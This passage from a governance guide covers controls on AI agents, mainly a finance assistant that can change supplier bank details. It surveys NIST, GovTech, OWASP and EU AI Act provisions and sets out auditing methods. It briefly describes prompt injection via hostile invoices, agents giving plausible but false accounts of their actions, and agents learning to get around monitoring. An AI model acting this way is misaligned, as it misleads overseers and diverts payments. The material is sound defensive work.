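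NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) is a project to write five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. It was called COSAiS until October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it still covers the same technology. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October, it had published a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft of either agent overlay.

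In the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though some may also suit companies that use such agents.

A company that adopts these practices should check which incidents they cover. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. A footnote classifies actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the fraudulent bank change wouldn't count as a control incident. It would still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, which includes unauthorised threats to the integrity of information. If the finance department copied the control-incident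 definition into its procedures, its drills and reporting criteria could leave out the attack it is most likely to face.

Two of the ideas transfer well to the accounts assistant. The agencies want organisations to set criteria for near-misses, which here could include a hostile invoice that the model ignored. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which matters because a supplier who hasn't been paid may be the first to notice a fraud.

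NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. This advice is voluntary too, so a company that merely uses an agent doesn't have to follow it, although it might influence what the company's own auditor expects.

### Singapore and OWASP

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025) from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) gives more technical detail. It links 46 risks to 108 controls, some of which appear under several risks. Some entries include a way to test the control. For example, GovTech wants tool servers to check credentials on every request, and suggests testing this by trying a revoked credential after a successful login. A similar test could have shown Cline that one of its tokens still worked.

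GovTech also wants human approval before high-impact actions such as financial transactions. The approval screen should show what will happen, why the agent chose the action and what the consequences could be. The agent's reason is the least reliable of the three, because malicious text in an invoice can influence it.

Singapore's financial regulator is less confident that human approval can keep up with AI agents. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore worked with banks and technology companies on a July white paper about safeguards that operate while an agent runs. It describes human approval as a defence that doesn't scale to agents working at machine speed. Both positions can be right if only rare actions, such as bank changes, need approval.

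OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The Five Eyes agencies include it in their further reading and recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling (working out how an attacker might proceed). They caution that OWASP's separate list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents. A company can discuss ten risks in one meeting, and GovTech's catalogue is more useful afterwards, for choosing controls for each risk.

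### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on logging, oversight and incident reporting apply only to high-risk systems. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
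| Article 26: assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73: report serious incidents, normally within 15 days at most | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The first two duties were also due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The earlier new date applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

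Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't mention it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027. A separate article also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to report serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

An assistant that pays suppliers doesn't appear to be one of the listed uses, so these duties probably won't apply to it. They could apply if the company also used it to screen job applicants. A company that builds a high-risk agent and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer, and has both sets of duties.

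Article 26 is still a useful model. *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system may present a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. This is a legally required corrective control. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a false account number in an agent's memory can misdirect payments long after the original invoice.

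*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act predates the widespread use of agents and argues that it faces significant obstacles in governing them. The July amendments do mention agentic AI, but in a list of codes showing which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine.

Data protection law already applies to many companies, and the leaked supplier list contains personal data if it includes sole traders' names and bank details. Reed and colleagues argue that a company can't escape responsibility under the EU's data protection regulation by blaming its AI, because the company decided to use it. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after an automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. It said no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument.

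Reed and colleagues also conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions can't be enough on its own, and that the company must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. This amounts to a legal case for preventive controls as well as detective ones.

### When human oversight is meaningful

The AI Act relies heavily on human overseers. According to the summary of Article 14 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these overseers should understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it when necessary. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

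Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Oversight means something only if reviewers can see what the system is doing, understand it, and have the authority and practical capacity to intervene.
2. Agents choose their own methods, so their actions are hard to predict.
3. An agent's explanation of its actions may be plausible but false, so reviewers can't reliably find out what went wrong.
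4. Reviewers who look at the results afterwards therefore can't correct the system, and oversight becomes a formality.

They add that the law can leave a company better off not knowing about a problem. A company that monitors its agent closely produces evidence that it knew, and monitoring required by one regulator can expose a breach of another regulator's rules.

They propose that reviewers oversee agents during operation, with live access to logs and test results, clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the authority to suspend an agent. They think this is feasible only with automation. Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden similarly said in July that human oversight of every action was unlikely to be practical, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

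An automated supervisor may share the blind spots of the agent it monitors. Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that training may teach agents to get around monitoring.

Another reply is that the third step matters less for some controls than for others. A clerk who phones a supplier about a new account number doesn't need to know why the model proposed it. She can see the old and new numbers, understands what a bank account is, has the authority to refuse and handles two requests a week, so she meets all the conditions in the first step. The criticism applies much more strongly to a clerk who has to review a thousand routine payments each day or judge an agent's long-term plan.

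Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the requirement that providers enable this awareness and describe an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A training course could satisfy an awareness requirement without making anyone better at refusing a bad request. A company would learn more by planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

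### How an auditor tests a control

Auditors test whether a control's design could work and whether the control actually operated over a period. A control can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose clerks phone to confirm every change of bank details but call the number printed on the invoice. Every call is made and logged, but the design fails because a fraudster can put their own number on the invoice. If the procedure instead tells clerks to call the number on file, but they skip the call on busy days, the control is well designed but doesn't operate consistently.

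An auditor tests the design by following one change from the first request to the updated record. The auditor looks for ways around the control, such as creating a second record for the same supplier, and checks who can override it. The control's owner must also have the authority to act when the control fails.

To test whether a control operates, the auditor needs evidence from a whole period, often several months or a year. Asking the clerks whether they make the calls isn't enough. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have log retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve the records.

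The auditor should start from the supplier file's version history and look for a phone call before each change. If the auditor starts from the call log instead, every call will probably match a change, and changes that nobody phoned about won't come up. The assistant's own log is also a poor starting point, since it omits changes made by other routes.

For frequent actions, an auditor examines a random sample. If a control fails in a share `f` of cases, the chance that a sample of `n` contains no failures is about:

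`(1 − f)^n`

If a control fails 5% of the time, a sample of 25 cases has a 28% chance of containing no failures. A sample of 59 brings that chance below 5%. At two changes of bank details a week, the finance department has only about 104 a year, so it can check them all.

A policy gate with fixed rules should treat identical requests identically, so an auditor can test each rule once and then confirm that nobody changed the rules or bypassed the gate during the audit period. One test isn't enough for a language model or a clerk, because either may handle the same request differently next time.

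A year of clean records may also mean only that nobody attempted fraud. To test whether the control would stop a fraud, the auditor can simulate one. The auditor creates a test supplier whose phone number reaches the auditor, then sends an invoice with new bank details. If a clerk calls, the auditor answers as the supplier and denies having changed banks. The control passes if the old account number stays in place and the clerk reports the attempt. The payment system should block real payments to the test supplier in case the control fails.

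### A control record for changes of bank details

A control record puts all of this in one place. The finance department's record might look like this, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A payment goes to an account the supplier never authorised, because hostile content or a forged request led someone or something to change the supplier's bank details |
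| Type | Preventive relative to E3, the change to the supplier record |
| Control | The policy gate allows a change only if one employee has opened a request with the exact account number and a second has confirmed it by calling the number on file before the request arrived. It sends requests without a recorded call to the head of accounts payable, who must arrange one. It blocks everything else |
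| Scope | All changes to supplier accounts, whether by the assistant, a clerk or a bulk upload, including new records for existing suppliers |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, who can suspend the assistant |
| Evidence | The request; the time of the call, the number dialled and the person reached; the gate's decision and rule version; the supplier file's version history |
| Design test | Every year, and after any change to the gate, the records system or the assistant's tools, an auditor follows one change through and tries to get around the control in a test copy |
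| Operating test | Every month, someone outside accounts payable matches each change in the version history to a request and an earlier call. Every quarter, an auditor plants two fraudulent requests |
| Failure threshold | One change without a matching request and earlier call, or one planted request that succeeds |
| Response to failure | Stop the assistant from changing bank details, hold payments to recently changed accounts, and phone every supplier whose details changed since the last successful test |
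| Residual risk | A fraudster controls the supplier's phone line, two employees collude, or someone at the supplier confirms a false account |

The threshold is a single failure because changes are rare and one bad change can cost $50,000. The same threshold would make no sense for an injection filter, which will miss some attacks. The filter's record should instead specify a rate, such as the share of planted invoices it must catch, and a limit on false alarms.

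Suppose the check for June finds nine changes but only eight recorded calls. The clerk responsible for the ninth change is sure that she phoned the supplier and forgot to record it. The supplier confirms the new account, so no money went to the wrong place. The control has still failed, because the gate should have held a change with no recorded call. The auditor now has to find out how the change got through, because the next one to get through the same way might come from a fraudulent invoice.
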